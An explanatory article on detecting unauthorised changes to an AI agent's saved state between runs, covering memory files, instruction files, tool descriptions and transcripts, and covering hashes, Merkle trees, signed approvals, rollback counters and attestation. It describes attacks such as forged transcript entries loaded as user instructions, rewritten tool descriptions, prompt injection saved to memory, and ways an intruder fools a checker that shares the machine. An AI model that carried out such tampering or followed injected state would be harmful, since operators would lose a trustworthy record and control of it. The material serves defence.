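# Detecting Outside Changes to an AI System's State After a Run Has Ended

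## What an AI system leaves behind when a run ends, and who can change it

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model writes text, the software carries out any tool calls in it and returns the results to the model, and this repeats until the model stops. A run is one such execution, from its start until the system stops acting and writing. It leaves behind files and settings that later runs start from. Detecting outside changes to an AI system's state means finding out, after a run ends, whether someone altered those files and settings without authority before their next use or audit.

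Suppose a company's agent finishes its maintenance work one evening. Its memory file contains a months-old instruction to keep customer backups for 90 days. During the night, someone with access to the machine changes the 90 to a 9. In the morning, an operator asks the agent to free some disk space. The harness (the software that runs the agent, calls its tools and usually writes its record) loads the memory file, and the agent deletes every backup older than nine days. The record of the morning's run shows that the agent looked up the retention rule and followed it. The model worked as it should, and a filter for malicious text would not have flagged the altered line.

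### The parts of the state

State is everything a finished run leaves behind that can affect a later run or a later judgement of the finished one. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test for what it calls self-state: a resource belongs to it if changing the resource can influence the agent's future decisions, tool use or retained knowledge, whatever the file is called. This covers instructions, memory and configuration (which includes the schedule of recurring tasks). *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also includes permissions, credentials, lists of open commitments and audit records. The broader definition seems right for this purpose, because a revoked credential that reappears between runs changes what the agent can do in the next one, even though it isn't a memory.

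**Weights** are the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model turns input into output. They are stored in files on disk, and a serving program copies them into the memory of the processors that answer requests. A training or release pipeline normally writes the disk copy, and nothing usually needs to write to the copy in memory after it is loaded. Someone who alters either copy could change the answers to all users, or only the answers to inputs that contain a chosen trigger. The two copies can differ, so an unaltered file on disk is only weak evidence that the copy in memory is unaltered. If a provider hosts the model, the agent's owner normally cannot access either copy. Work on agent security tends to leave weights aside. Chen, Denis and colleagues put attacks on them out of scope. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares agents with operating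 systems, treats the model as a processor and examines only what surrounds it.

**The system prompt and instruction files** are text that developers, administrators and users write to steer the model. *Memorix* (2026) explains that the harness finds rule files such as AGENTS.md before the loop starts and inserts them in full, and that a rule file can import others. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allows imports up to four files deep. An edit to an imported file can therefore change the agent's instructions while the main instruction file stays byte-for-byte identical. The agent often has write access too; *Bad Memory* (2026) notes that coding agents can update the instruction files they load at the start of a session. An edit could remove a safety limit or add a standing instruction, but the model may not follow the change, because Claude Code supplies these files as context and does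 not enforce them as settings.

**Long-term memory** consists of notes that the model writes for itself. Claude Code keeps them as plain text files that a user can edit or delete at any time. At the start of every conversation, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever is less, and the model opens more detailed files when it needs them. A change to a detail file therefore has no effect until a run opens that file, which may be weeks later. Adding lines at the top of the index can also push an old rule past the loading limit, so that it is no longer loaded automatically even though it is still in the file.

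**Tool descriptions** are the texts the model reads to learn what each tool does and what to send to it. When an agent reaches a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, the service's operator writes the description. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clawed and Dangerous*, a review of 50 papers, that this makes tool integration a supply-chain problem, because independent and possibly untrusted parties write and distribute the tools. This part of the state therefore often comes from somebody else's computer, and the operator has every right to rewrite it. A new sentence in a description could lead the agent to attach confidential notes to an otherwise ordinary request.

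**The saved transcript**, written by the harness, contains a run's messages, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic's *claude directory*, a reference page for Claude Code's files, warns that transcripts are stored unencrypted and protected only by the operating system's file permissions. Auditors read a transcript as evidence, but the harness can also load it to resume the conversation. When Li and colleagues inserted a forged record into saved transcripts, all three command-line agents they tested (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) loaded it as a user message on resuming. A single edit can therefore both falsify the record of a past run and insert an instruction into the next one.

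**Logs** record events such as tool calls, errors and accesses for the people who operate the system. The harness writes many of them, and the operating system and outside services write others. Logs seldom go back to the model, so changing them mostly affects how people later judge what happened, such as who an investigator thinks deleted the backups. When an audit log is kept inside the agent, the agent being audited writes it. Li and colleagues compared agents with a textbook list of 116 operating-system mechanisms and found that 65 were missing, including tamper-proof audit.

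Most of these parts act on a later run through the context window, the block of text that the model reads at one time. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in coding agents, what the harness puts there can affect every later action. Even a small edit can have this effect. Chen, Denis and colleagues sort edits by size, from replacing a whole file down to changing four bytes or fewer, which is enough to flip a digit or turn "true" into "false". They also include an attack that removes permission to read the file without changing its contents. Some loaders treat an unreadable file as missing and continue without it.

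### Why the state may differ from what the run left

Drift is any difference between the state a run leaves and the state someone finds later. Most drift presumably has innocent causes, and people will soon ignore a check that treats all of it as an attack.

The most common innocent changes are approved updates, such as an owner correcting an instruction file or an administrator adding a tool. *ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design for checking agents' memory and tool descriptions, represents an approved update as a triple (κ, x, x′), meaning that the user agrees to change component κ of the state from content x to content x′. A checker (whatever program, device, person or model decides whether the state has changed) can account for a difference if the approval covers those exact contents. If the owner edits the file directly without such an approval, the checker finds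 the same kind of difference that an intruder would leave.

The system's own background writes also cause drift. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set retention period but keeps the memory files. A missing transcript may therefore have been deleted by routine clean-up or by someone trying to hide something, and its absence alone isn't enough to tell which.

Accidental corruption comes from failing disks, interrupted writes and software bugs. Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025) gives two examples from 2023. A corrupted database file led the US aviation authority to halt all departing flights, and a bug put some ChatGPT users' conversation histories into other users' accounts.

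An external change is one that someone makes after the run without authority. Comparing bytes cannot distinguish it from approved or routine changes, because authority depends on people's permissions. The checker also needs a record of what the owner approved and what the system's routine jobs did, and someone could alter that record too.

Schneier and Ottenheimer define integrity as "the guarantee that data will not be modified without authorization", together with the requirement that all transformations of the data be verifiable. They divide it into input integrity (the quality and authenticity of what enters a system), processing integrity (correct transformation of inputs into outputs), storage integrity (correctness of what a system stores and communicates) and contextual integrity (use of information according to the norms of its setting). The edit to the backup rule is a failure of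 storage integrity. They also require data to be accurate, which is a separate property from being unaltered, since a file can be false from the moment an agent writes it and stay unchanged for years. They are optimistic about the remedies because they think the tools for systems with integrity already exist. That is fair for the cryptography, but the findings of Li and colleagues suggest that developers have mostly not built the tools into deployed agents. Chen, Wang and colleagues likewise rank the integrity of persistent memory among the weak areas of the research they reviewed.

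### Out-of-band and in-band changes

An out-of-band change is made directly to the stored state, bypassing the system's ordinary way of writing. The deleted zero is an example. Jin and colleagues give two more. In a "rug pull", a tool provider registers a harmless description, passes the customer's review and then rewrites the description to include hidden directions. In a rollback, someone replaces the current state with an older version that was once valid. For example, an organisation's memory file first records approval of an outside vendor's code-review service, and a later version withdraws that approval for confidential material. An attacker stops the agent and restores the old file, and the agent resumes under an approval that no longer holds. Inspecting the restored file's content doesn't reveal the change, because every word in it is genuine.

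An in-band change is one that the system writes itself, through its ordinary path, because of something it read. For example, a web page or an email may contain an instruction (a prompt injection) that the agent saves to its own memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) assumes an attacker who can neither read nor directly modify the memory and has to induce the agent to write to it. *ASTELD* (2026) lists both in-band and out-of-band routes for OpenClaw, an agent that keeps its personality and accumulated knowledge in plain text files in the user's home directory. An attacker can reach those files by prompt injection, which is in-band, or by direct file access, which is out-of-band. A malicious skill, an add-on package of instructions and sometimes code, could work either way, depending on whether the agent follows the skill's instructions and writes to the file or the skill's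 code does so directly.

In-band changes are hard to pick out for a reason that Chen, Denis and colleagues put formally. Let L(R) be the legitimate operations on a piece of state R, and A(R) the operations that an attacker induces. Let π(x) be what a given detector observes of an operation x, such as the account, the file, the kind of operation and its metadata. The detector must fail on some case whenever

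there is an a in A(R) and an ℓ in L(R) with π(a) = π(ℓ),

because it receives the same input for both and can only give the same verdict. The same agent, under the same account, appends a line to the same file. Chen, Denis and colleagues do not claim that every attack overlaps with a legitimate update in this way, and a detector that also reads the content or knows where the text came from has more to go on.

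The agent writes an in-band change before its run ends, so any copy or fingerprint of the state from the end of that run already includes the change, and a later comparison will show no difference. The same is true of a false record made during the run. Li and colleagues found that all three of their agents accepted a time that a tool returned. If a tool gives Tuesday's date on a Thursday, the agent may write Tuesday into its record, and the transcript will contain the error even if nobody changes it from outside. If someone had instead altered the date on Friday, after the run, the file might look the same. Only a reference from the end of the run (a stored value against which the checker compares the present state) could distinguish the two cases.

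### The cryptographic tools

A **cryptographic hash function** turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. NIST, the US standards institute, requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance, or two different inputs that produce the same digest. Simple checksums also detect accidental errors but, according to IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function*, they were not designed to withstand deliberate manipulation.

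A **keyed digest** is computed from both a file and a secret key. Anyone who edits the file can compute a new plain digest to match it, but they need the key to compute a matching keyed digest. The protection lasts only as long as the editor doesn't have the key.

A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the public one. A valid signature shows that the key's holder approved the content at some time, but not that the content is the latest version. This is why Jin and colleagues stress that signatures protect integrity and not freshness. The restored memory file in the rollback scenario could still have a valid signature.

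A **hash chain** links records in order by computing each digest from the new record and the previous digest, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ), where H is the hash function, mᵢ is the i-th record and ‖ means joining end to end. Changing any record changes that record's digest and every later one, so one trustworthy copy of the last digest is enough to detect a change to any record up to that point.

A **Merkle tree** does a similar job for large collections. It hashes each record, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root digest remains. To check one record among a million against the root, a verifier needs only about 20 other digests.

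TechTarget defines a **trusted execution environment** as an area of a device's main processor that is separate from the main operating system. The hardware keeps the machine's other software from reading or altering what runs inside, and it can attest to a remote party which code is running there. Intel and AMD both sell versions. The isolation does not extend to the disk. Jin and colleagues point out that an attacker who cannot read the environment's encrypted files can still replace them with older copies.

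### What the evidence has to answer

The evidence for any of these tools has to show whether a change can be found, who can find it, and what a clean result proves. Finding the deleted zero depends on whether someone stored a reference before that night and whether the reference covers the memory file. It matters who does the checking because a program on the same machine, an auditor elsewhere and the model itself have access to different things, and the intruder may control some of them. A clean result shows at most that the present state matches the reference. It doesn't show whether the reference is genuine and current, whether the contents were ever true, or what happened in the hours before the check. If the intruder puts the zero back before noon, a check at noon will find the file in order even though the backups are gone.

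## How a check after the run finds a change

System administrators faced this problem in the early 1990s, when intruders who broke into Unix machines often altered programs so that they could get back in later. Administrators had trouble finding every alteration. In *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire*, Kim and Spafford (1993) describe the tool they wrote at Purdue University to find these alterations. An administrator installs clean software on a machine with no network connection. Tripwire computes a digest of each file on a list and saves the digests in a database, and the administrator moves the database and the program to read-only media. Tripwire then recomputes the digests regularly, perhaps once a day, and reports every file that is new, missing or different. The administrator accepts the changes they can explain and investigates the others.

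Earlier tools compared a file's length, owner and last-modified date with saved values. An intruder with full control of the machine could rewrite the file's contents without changing any of these. A digest depends on every byte of the file, so comparing digests reveals the rewrite. Checks on an agent's state follow much the same steps, but several are harder because agents constantly write to their own state.

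### Taking the snapshot

The files must stop changing before the checker reads them. Writing often continues after an agent's last message, because the harness may still be saving logs or condensing the memory in the background. If the checker reads a half-written file, the digest it computes will match neither the old version nor the finished one, and the next check will report a change that nobody made. Tripwire's instructions call for single-user mode, so that nobody else can change the files while it reads them. An agent's harness can pause its own writing processes, or the file system can make an instant copy for the checker to read.

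The checker also needs a definite point at which the state ends. *AgentDID* (2026), an identity protocol for agents, tests whether an agent has lost part of a conversation by having the agent and its verifier each hash their copy of the whole context and comparing the results. The agent has to leave out the verifier's request. The verifier computed its own hash before sending that request, so including it would make two identical histories look different.

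The next step is to fix the encoding. A program may save a memory entry's fields in a different order, or write a number as 90 one day and 90.0 the next. The bytes then differ, and so does the digest, even though the content is the same. A canonical encoding prevents these false alarms by allowing exactly one sequence of bytes for each content. Kim and Spafford needed one because different computers store the bytes of a number in opposite orders. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) addresses a similar problem in a memory system that gives each entry a score between 0.1 and 3.0, which sets how readily the system retrieves it. Programming languages can differ in how they handle decimal fractions, so the system hashes each score as a whole number of thousandths, from 100 to 3,000.

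A careless encoding can also give two different contents the same bytes. If it joins fields end to end, "ab" followed by "c" and "a" followed by "bc" both become "abc". Ouyang and Hou (2026) warn in *MemLineage*, a design for signed agent memory, that this ambiguity would let an attacker make two distinct entries share one signature. Their design uses a standard binary format with fixed rules for ordering the fields. Saidi's design puts the length of a company's name before the name and gives every other field a fixed width.

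The snapshot should record file names and permissions as well as file contents. If it has no list of file names, the checker won't detect a new instruction file that the harness will load in a later run. If it leaves out permissions, the checker won't detect that someone has made the memory file unreadable, because the file's contents haven't changed. Tripwire records the names and lets the administrator choose which other attributes to watch.

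Then the checker computes the digests. Kim and Spafford tested several functions on 254,686 files from seven computers. They counted 24,375 collisions (different files sharing a value) for a simple 16-bit checksum, five for a 32-bit one and none for any of the 128-bit digests. Those collisions happened by chance, but an attacker can search for one deliberately. On a workstation of the time, Kim and Spafford could match the 16-bit checksum of the Unix login program in 0.42 seconds and a 32-bit one in four hours. Tripwire used MD5 and Snefru by default. Cryptographers have since found ways to make collisions in both. Saidi uses the newer SHA-256, as do Ouyang and Hou.

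Finally, the checker stores the result as the reference. Anyone who can rewrite the reference can make an altered state pass the check, so Kim and Spafford wanted it kept on read-only media or on a server with strict control over who could log in. An anchor is a copy of the reference kept where it cannot be changed by anyone who can change the state.

### From a changed root to the altered entry

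A single digest of the whole memory can detect the deleted zero from the overnight example, but can't locate it. A Merkle tree can do both. Merkle used these trees for signatures in *A Digital Signature Based on a Conventional Encryption Function* (1988), and Amazon's engineers later used them to find differences between copies of a database (*Amazon's Dynamo*, 2007).

Suppose the agent's memory has 1,024 entries and the rule about backups is number 613. When the evening's run ends, the checker hashes every entry and combines the digests in neighbouring pairs, reaching the root after ten rounds. The whole tree has 2,047 digests and takes up about 65 kilobytes. The intruder's edit changes the digest of entry 613 and the ten digests above it, leaving the other 2,036 the same.

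In the morning, the checker builds a new tree from the current memory and compares its root with the reference root. They differ, so it compares the two digests just below them. The digest for entries 1 to 512 matches the reference, so the checker can rule out that half of the memory. The digest for entries 513 to 1,024 does not match, so the checker compares the pair of digests below it. Repeating this at each level narrows the difference to entries 513–768, then 513–640, 577–640, 609–640, 609–624, 609–616, 613–616, 613–614, and at the tenth level to entry 613 alone. Below the root, the checker has compared 20 digests. If the intruder had altered several entries, the checker would have followed every branch that differed.

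Even with the tree, the checker still had to read the memory and hash all 1,024 entries again in the morning. For Amazon, the tree reduced network traffic because two machines could find their differences without sending each other all their data. For an agent's memory, the main benefit is that only the 32-byte root needs an anchor, and the rest of the reference tree can stay on the agent's own disk. At each level, the checker hashes the two stored digests together and confirms that the result matches the parent it has already accepted, so it would detect a forged digest in the stored tree.

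If leaves are assigned by position, inserting an entry at the top shifts all the others and changes almost every digest. Amazon assigns leaves to named keys instead. Saidi's system prefixes entries with one byte and joined pairs with another before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off an inner digest as an entry. *MemMark* (2026) keeps a tree of an agent's memory decisions for each session, and every record carries its own path to the signed root, so if someone deletes half the records, an auditor can still check the surviving ones individually.

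### What a mismatch proves

A mismatch proves that the bytes now differ from the bytes used to make the reference, but it doesn't identify who or what changed them. Users told Kim and Spafford that Tripwire had detected several intruders, but also colleagues who had updated a system without telling anyone, and at least one failing disk. The last two surprised Kim and Spafford. Administrators valued being able to update the database more than almost any other feature, because files kept changing for reasons they hadn't foreseen.

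The owner can tell only that the change happened between the last check that matched and the first that didn't. The digest also doesn't show how serious the change is, because correcting a spelling and deleting a zero both produce a completely different digest. Nobody can recover the old text from the digest, so the owner needs a saved copy to learn that the rule used to give 90 days. Kim and Spafford decided against keeping full copies because they could double the storage a system needed. An agent's notes are usually small enough that storage is hardly a concern, but it still is for model weights. The owner can check the saved copy against the anchored digest before relying on it.

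Tripwire reports changes but does not repair or lock the altered files. Kim and Spafford discuss another tool, ATP, which automatically made altered files inaccessible, and they object that an attacker could trigger it deliberately to deny people the use of their own system. If a checker locked an agent's memory after any change, someone could stop the agent just by adding a space to that memory.

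### Telling an outside change from an approved one

Approvals that name the content before and after a change, like those in Jin and colleagues' design, can account for several changes in a row. The checker looks for an approval that starts at the reference, then one that starts where the first ended, and so on until it reaches the present digest. Suppose the owner approved a change from 90 days to 60, and the rule now reads 9. No approval starts at 60, so the later change to 9 is unexplained.

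Signatures make such approvals hard to forge. In Saidi's system, only one component, the "housekeeper", may change a memory's retrieval score, and it signs a digest of five things together:

(company, memory, old score, new score, authorising record).

If an intruder edits the score in the database, it no longer matches the last signed value. Copying a genuine signature from another memory doesn't help, because the signature covers the memory's identifier. Each change must also start from the score where the previous one ended, so nobody can insert a different history in the middle. In Saidi's own tests on an isolated database, the verifier caught all four kinds of tampering tried. A database administrator can still write anything to the database, but these checks make the change detectable as long as the signing key is safe. An intruder who controls the harness may well be able to use that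 key.

Signatures also don't show where an entry's content came from. Ouyang and Hou describe an attacker who plants pieces of an instruction on several web pages. The agent reads the pages, writes a summary and signs it, and the signature is valid. They propose recording which earlier entries influenced each new one and refusing sensitive actions that depend, directly or indirectly, on untrusted entries. The record is only as accurate as the estimate of influence, which a language model may have to make. Chen, Wang and colleagues sketch a memory entry that would carry signed links to the user's request, the planning step and the tool call behind it, so that the owner could quarantine every entry from a session later found to be compromised.

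For files that come from a publisher, such as tool packages or model weights, a list of known versions is simpler. Kim and Spafford mention a package from Texas A&M University that came with digests of known versions of system programs. A file that has changed since yesterday may still be acceptable if it matches a version on the list. Someone has to keep the list up to date and remove withdrawn versions, or an attacker can bring back an old release with a known flaw.

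Another approach is to freeze the state when the run ends. If nothing has permission to write to the memory between runs, any difference found later needs an explanation. This works quite well for instruction files and memory but badly for logs, which other programs add to between runs. Tripwire has a setting for such files that ignores growth and changes to the digest, but an intruder could then rewrite an old line undetected while the file grows normally. A stricter checker can record the log's length at the snapshot and later hash only that many bytes from the beginning, so that it detects changes to old lines and ignores new ones at the end. Hash-chained logs extend this protection to each new line.

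### What a match leaves open

The state may already have been bad when the checker took the snapshot, as it is after any in-band change. With Tripwire, the solution was to take the snapshot from a fresh installation, but an agent that has been reading web pages for months has no such clean starting point. If an intruder alters the state between the agent's last write and the snapshot, the snapshot also records the altered state as the reference.

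Simply comparing two digests can't show that someone changed the state and then changed it back. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, study this problem in small networked devices whose owners check the software remotely. Malicious code can replace the device's program, do its work and erase itself before the next check, so both checks find the right program. More frequent checks leave the intruder less time, but they don't rule this out. They propose RATA, which is meant to make even such a short-lived change detectable afterwards, with one version for devices that have a clock and another for devices without one.

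The third possibility is that the state changes after the check and before its next use. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for it within agents' runs, where an agent reads something with one tool call and relies on it in a later one. They judged by hand that 56 of 66 office, banking and travel tasks were open to the problem. For example, someone might swap a file after an agent looks it up and before the agent acts on it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes later work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

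Lilienthal and Hong tried to detect the risky pairs of calls automatically from the tools' descriptions, but found only 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference sequences and 14% in plans the agent produced. Joining the two calls into one operation worked much better, cutting the average gap in their messaging tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. A change could still happen in that time, and they measured the gap in only one of the four task environments.

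An intruder can change the memory after a checker approves it and before the agent loads it, and between runs this gap can last for hours. The harness can remove the gap by reading the file once, hashing the copy it read and giving that same copy to the model. A later edit on disk then has no effect on what the model receives. The harness has to do this at every load, because agents open some memory files only in the middle of a run. For this reason, Saidi's system and Ouyang and Hou's both verify each entry when it is retrieved, and Saidi's returns nothing if the verification fails.

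### Exact and approximate comparison

A checker that compares exact digests raises an alarm at every difference, including those that don't matter. It could instead compute how similar the old and new states are and raise an alarm only when the similarity falls below a threshold. But a small change can be harmful. Deleting the zero removes one character, while a new version of the memory software that adds a space to the end of each of the 1,024 entries adds 1,024 characters. A threshold loose enough to let the spaces through will also let the deleted zero through, because the harmless change is about a thousand times larger.

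A score based on meaning would ignore the spaces, but it might not be much better at catching the missing zero. A model usually turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close the two lists are. "Keep backups for 90 days" and "Keep backups for 9 days" are about the same subject and use almost the same words, so their lists would probably be close.

Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source tool that keeps exact SHA-256 digests of values that should never change and uses looser checks, based on patterns and size limits, to look for other problems. In its developers' test, the tool caught 37 of 40 attack payloads. Two of the misses were access tokens slightly too long to match the pattern, and the other was a block of 58,913 bytes, just under the 64-kilobyte limit. Like similarity scores, the looser checks tolerate some variation, and an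 attacker who reads the published code can stay within it. The exact digests tolerate none, but they only work for values that are supposed to stay the same, and much of an agent's memory is expected to change.

A reasonable compromise is to decide in advance which differences are harmless, remove them and then compare exactly. For example, the checker might strip spaces from the ends of lines before hashing. Each such rule needs thought, since spaces at the beginning of a line can change what a configuration file means. Approximate comparison is harder to avoid when the bytes legitimately differ, for instance when a server has converted model weights to a less precise number format.

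### Checking only a sample

Hashing 1,024 short notes takes almost no time. Years of transcripts, or the weights of a large model on somebody else's server, are another matter, and a checker may prefer to test a random sample. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, developed a method for a customer who has stored a file with a company and kept no copy. The customer keeps a small amount of secret data, names some blocks at random, and the server must return a short proof computed from exactly those blocks. Their later journal article, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives the odds of catching a server that has altered some of them. If x of n entries have changed and the checker tests c different ones, the chance of hitting at least one changed entry is

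P = 1 − (n − x)/n × (n − 1 − x)/(n − 1) × … × (n − c + 1 − x)/(n − c + 1),

which is at least 1 − (1 − x/n)ᶜ. Each fraction is the chance that the next pick is also an unaltered entry.

With 10,000 entries, 100 of them altered, and 460 checks, the chance of finding at least one altered entry is at least 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or just over 99%. The size of the collection hardly matters, so about 460 checks would also be enough for a million entries if 1% of them had changed. This method works well against a storage company that quietly discards data to save money, because the company has to discard a lot to gain anything.

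An intruder may need to change only one entry. The formula then reduces to c/n, so checking 460 of 10,000 entries finds the change 4.6% of the time. To reach 99%, the checker would have to test 9,900 entries, so sampling would save almost no work. A checker who tests a fresh sample of 460 every day would need 98 days to reach a 99% chance of finding the altered entry, provided the intruder leaves it in place that long.

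Ateniese and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest storing extra data from which the owner can reconstruct damaged blocks. An attacker must then damage many blocks to destroy any data permanently, and sampling is likely to detect that much damage. The extra data protects an archive, where the owner mainly wants the original back, but it protects an agent's memory less because the harness would read the altered rule and act on it before anyone reconstructed the old one.

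## Why a checker that shares the system's state can be deceived

Whether a checker hashes every entry or only a sample, its verdict depends on the reference. Write s for the present state, r for the reference and H for the hash function. The check is then

V(s, r) = pass if H(s) = r, and alarm otherwise.

In the overnight example, the memory s gives 90 days when the evening's run ends. Suppose the harness saves r = H(s) in the same folder as s. During the night the intruder changes the memory to s′, which gives 9 days, then computes r′ = H(s′) and saves it over r. In the morning the checker computes H(s′), finds that it equals r′ and passes the file. Anyone can compute H, so the intruder can hide any alteration this way without breaking the hash function, and a longer digest wouldn't help.

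Now suppose the harness sent r to a machine that the intruder can't write to. To pass the check, the intruder needs a text that says 9 days and hashes to r. For SHA-256, nobody knows a practical method much better than trying variants, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The search is easier if the intruder influenced the original text, for instance through a web page that the agent copied into its notes, because they could then prepare two texts with the same digest in advance. That takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts for SHA-256, which is still infeasible, but an ordinary computer can do it for MD5. The reference protects the state only if H resists both kinds of search.

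The formula omits some steps of a real check. A program has to compute V, the operating system has to read the file and return its contents, and someone has to receive the verdict. An intruder who controls any of these steps can make the check pass without changing r.

### Shared storage and shared keys

Storing the reference beside the state is convenient because the harness has to write both at the end of every run. For the same reason, an account that can save the memory can usually save a new reference too. An intruder with that account can also roll both back together by copying the folder in March and restoring it in June. The intruder doesn't have to compute anything, because the March memory and the March reference are both genuine and match each other. The check then passes, although three months of approved changes are missing. An administrator can cause the same problem by accident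 when restoring a full backup after a disk failure. Jin and colleagues include rollbacks in the trials of their design.

A keyed digest stops an intruder who doesn't have the key. But the harness needs the key every time it saves, so the key is normally on the same machine, and whoever controls the harness can sign s′ as easily as the harness signed s. Keeping the key in a separate chip that never releases it prevents the intruder from copying it, but the intruder can still send s′ to the chip, which signs it without checking whether the owner approved it. The chip helps once the intruder loses access to the machine, because they can no longer sign anything. With a copied key, they could keep signing until the owner replaced it, and could also re-sign older records unless the system regularly changes its key and erases the old one.

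With a digital signature, the checker needs only the public key, which is itself a kind of reference. If that key is on the same disk as the memory, the intruder can generate a new key pair, sign s′ with the new private key, and replace the old public key with the new one.

### Shared code

An intruder who controls the machine can replace the checker with a program that always reports a match. Kim and Spafford kept the Tripwire program on read-only media for this reason. A genuine checker still depends on the compiler that built it and the operating system that runs it.

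*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the processor, can deceive someone who checks a program by reading its source. Thompson altered a compiler so that it recognised the source of the Unix login program and built a version that also accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second alteration that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations again. After building this compiler once, he could delete the alterations from the source, and the altered compiler would still turn the clean source into another altered compiler.

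Digests of the login program's source and the compiler's source would both match the published ones. Likewise, an auditor could confirm that nobody has changed the source code of an agent's harness even if the company runs a harness that an altered compiler built. Thompson warned that such alterations become harder to detect at lower levels, down to the microcode inside the processor. He concluded that you can't trust code you didn't totally create yourself, which would rule out trusting practically every computer in use.

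An annotated edition of Thompson's lecture cites a countermeasure from a later doctoral thesis. It usually requires a second, unrelated compiler. An auditor uses the second compiler to build the suspect compiler's clean source, then uses the resulting compiler to build the same source again. If the same input always produces the same output, the final output should match, bit for bit, what the suspect compiler produces from that source. An intruder could escape detection only by altering both compilers in matching ways. The auditor doesn't need to know that the second compiler is free of flaws.

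### Shared inputs

Even an unaltered checker can hash only what it receives. In the early 2000s, researchers proposed programs that would compute checksums of their own code while running, with up to hundreds of overlapping checks, so that an attacker would have to disable nearly all of them at once. Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji (2005), in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, noticed that all the checks rest on one assumption. Let D(x) be what a program gets when it reads memory address x as data, and I(x) what the processor gets when it fetches an instruction from x. The checks compute their checksums from D(x), so they protect the program only if

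D(x) = I(x) for every address x in the code.

Many processors handle reading code as data separately from fetching it for execution, and the operating system can influence both. Whoever controls the operating system can make the checks read an untouched copy while the processor executes an altered one. This defeats every check at once, and the attacker doesn't have to find or understand any of them. Van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster (2005) report in *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* that most general-purpose processors of the time were vulnerable to the attack.

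Giffin, Christodorescu and Kruger soon published a defence that uses self-modifying code, announced in the University of Wisconsin's *Software Tamper Resistance Paper Appeared at ACSAC 2005* (2005). If an attacker has set up separate copies of a program's code for reading and executing, the program can detect this by rewriting one of its instructions and then running it, because the two copies will no longer agree. An attacker could presumably still defeat this check by simulating the whole processor in software, though the program would run much more slowly.

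An agent's memory has the same weakness, because the checker and the model receive the file by different routes. An altered harness could give the checker the evening's copy, which says 90, and put the copy that says 9 in the model's context. A harness can also mislead the model and the record of the run together. An auditor can stop the machine from repeating a stored answer by sending it a fresh random number n and asking for H(n ‖ s), but an intruder who kept the evening's file can still compute the right answer. A right answer shows that the machine still has an unaltered copy, but the agent may load a different one.

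### A model that judges itself

An operator could ask the agent whether its own memory looks right. In the formula, the model's weights then replace the program that computes V, and the inputs include the instruction files and the suspect memory. All of these are parts of s. The agent normally remembers nothing of the evening's run apart from what is in those files, so it cannot compare the 9 with the original 90. It can judge only whether nine days is plausible, and the intruder can make that seem more plausible by adding a line saying that the owner shortened the period to save space.

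Someone who can alter the weights could train the model to say that everything is in order, and someone with access to the running model could overwrite its internal state as it reads. Asking a second copy of the same model adds little, because a text that misleads one copy will probably mislead the other. A model can still recognise that a changed rule is dangerous, which a digest can't, but it needs a trustworthy copy of the old text to do so.

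### Counters that only go up

To detect a joint rollback, the checker needs at least one value that the intruder can't roll back. One such value is the number in a monotonic counter, a hardware device that can add one to a number but never subtract. Each time the harness saves the state, it advances the counter and includes the new number, say 412, in the signed data. If the intruder restores the March folder, the signed data in it contains the number 290, and the checker rejects it because the counter is at 412.

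This requires one hardware operation for every save, and the designer has to plan for a power failure between the save and the increment, or the system may reject its owner's latest state. A counter also detects only old states, so it won't catch an intruder who can sign a new state and advance the counter to 413.

In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) tested counters of this kind in commercially available PCs. In many Windows computers, the security component that limits PIN guesses stores an encrypted and authenticated tally of wrong guesses in an ordinary flash memory chip. A thief can't read or edit the tally but can save a copy of the encrypted data before guessing and put it back afterwards. Newer flash chips have counters to prevent this. A simple restore failed on all the Intel machines tested and all the AMD machines with counters, but it worked on two AMD desktops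 without them.

Werling and colleagues defeated the counters in two ways, using cheap hardware attached to the chip's wiring. Under electrical disturbance, chips from one leading manufacturer leaked the key that authenticates the counter, which let the researchers forge its value. AMD's controller doesn't check that the counter has gone up, so they could also block the increments unnoticed. The longest time needed to find a four-digit PIN fell from 69 days to 40 hours. The researchers informed the manufacturers, but none has committed to fixing the underlying faults, though Microsoft now recommends PINs of at least six digits. These attacks need physical access, so the counters may still stop an intruder who breaks in over a network.

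### Isolated hardware and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment can keep the checker's code and keys away from the machine's operating system. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere confirm this, and *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes how it works. The processor collects a description of the protected program and the machine, and signs it with a key derived from a secret inside the chip. The manufacturer issues certificates for that key. The remote party traces the certificates back to the manufacturer and compares the signed description with the one it expects, which never has to be on the machine itself. If an intruder replaces the checker, the two descriptions no longer match.

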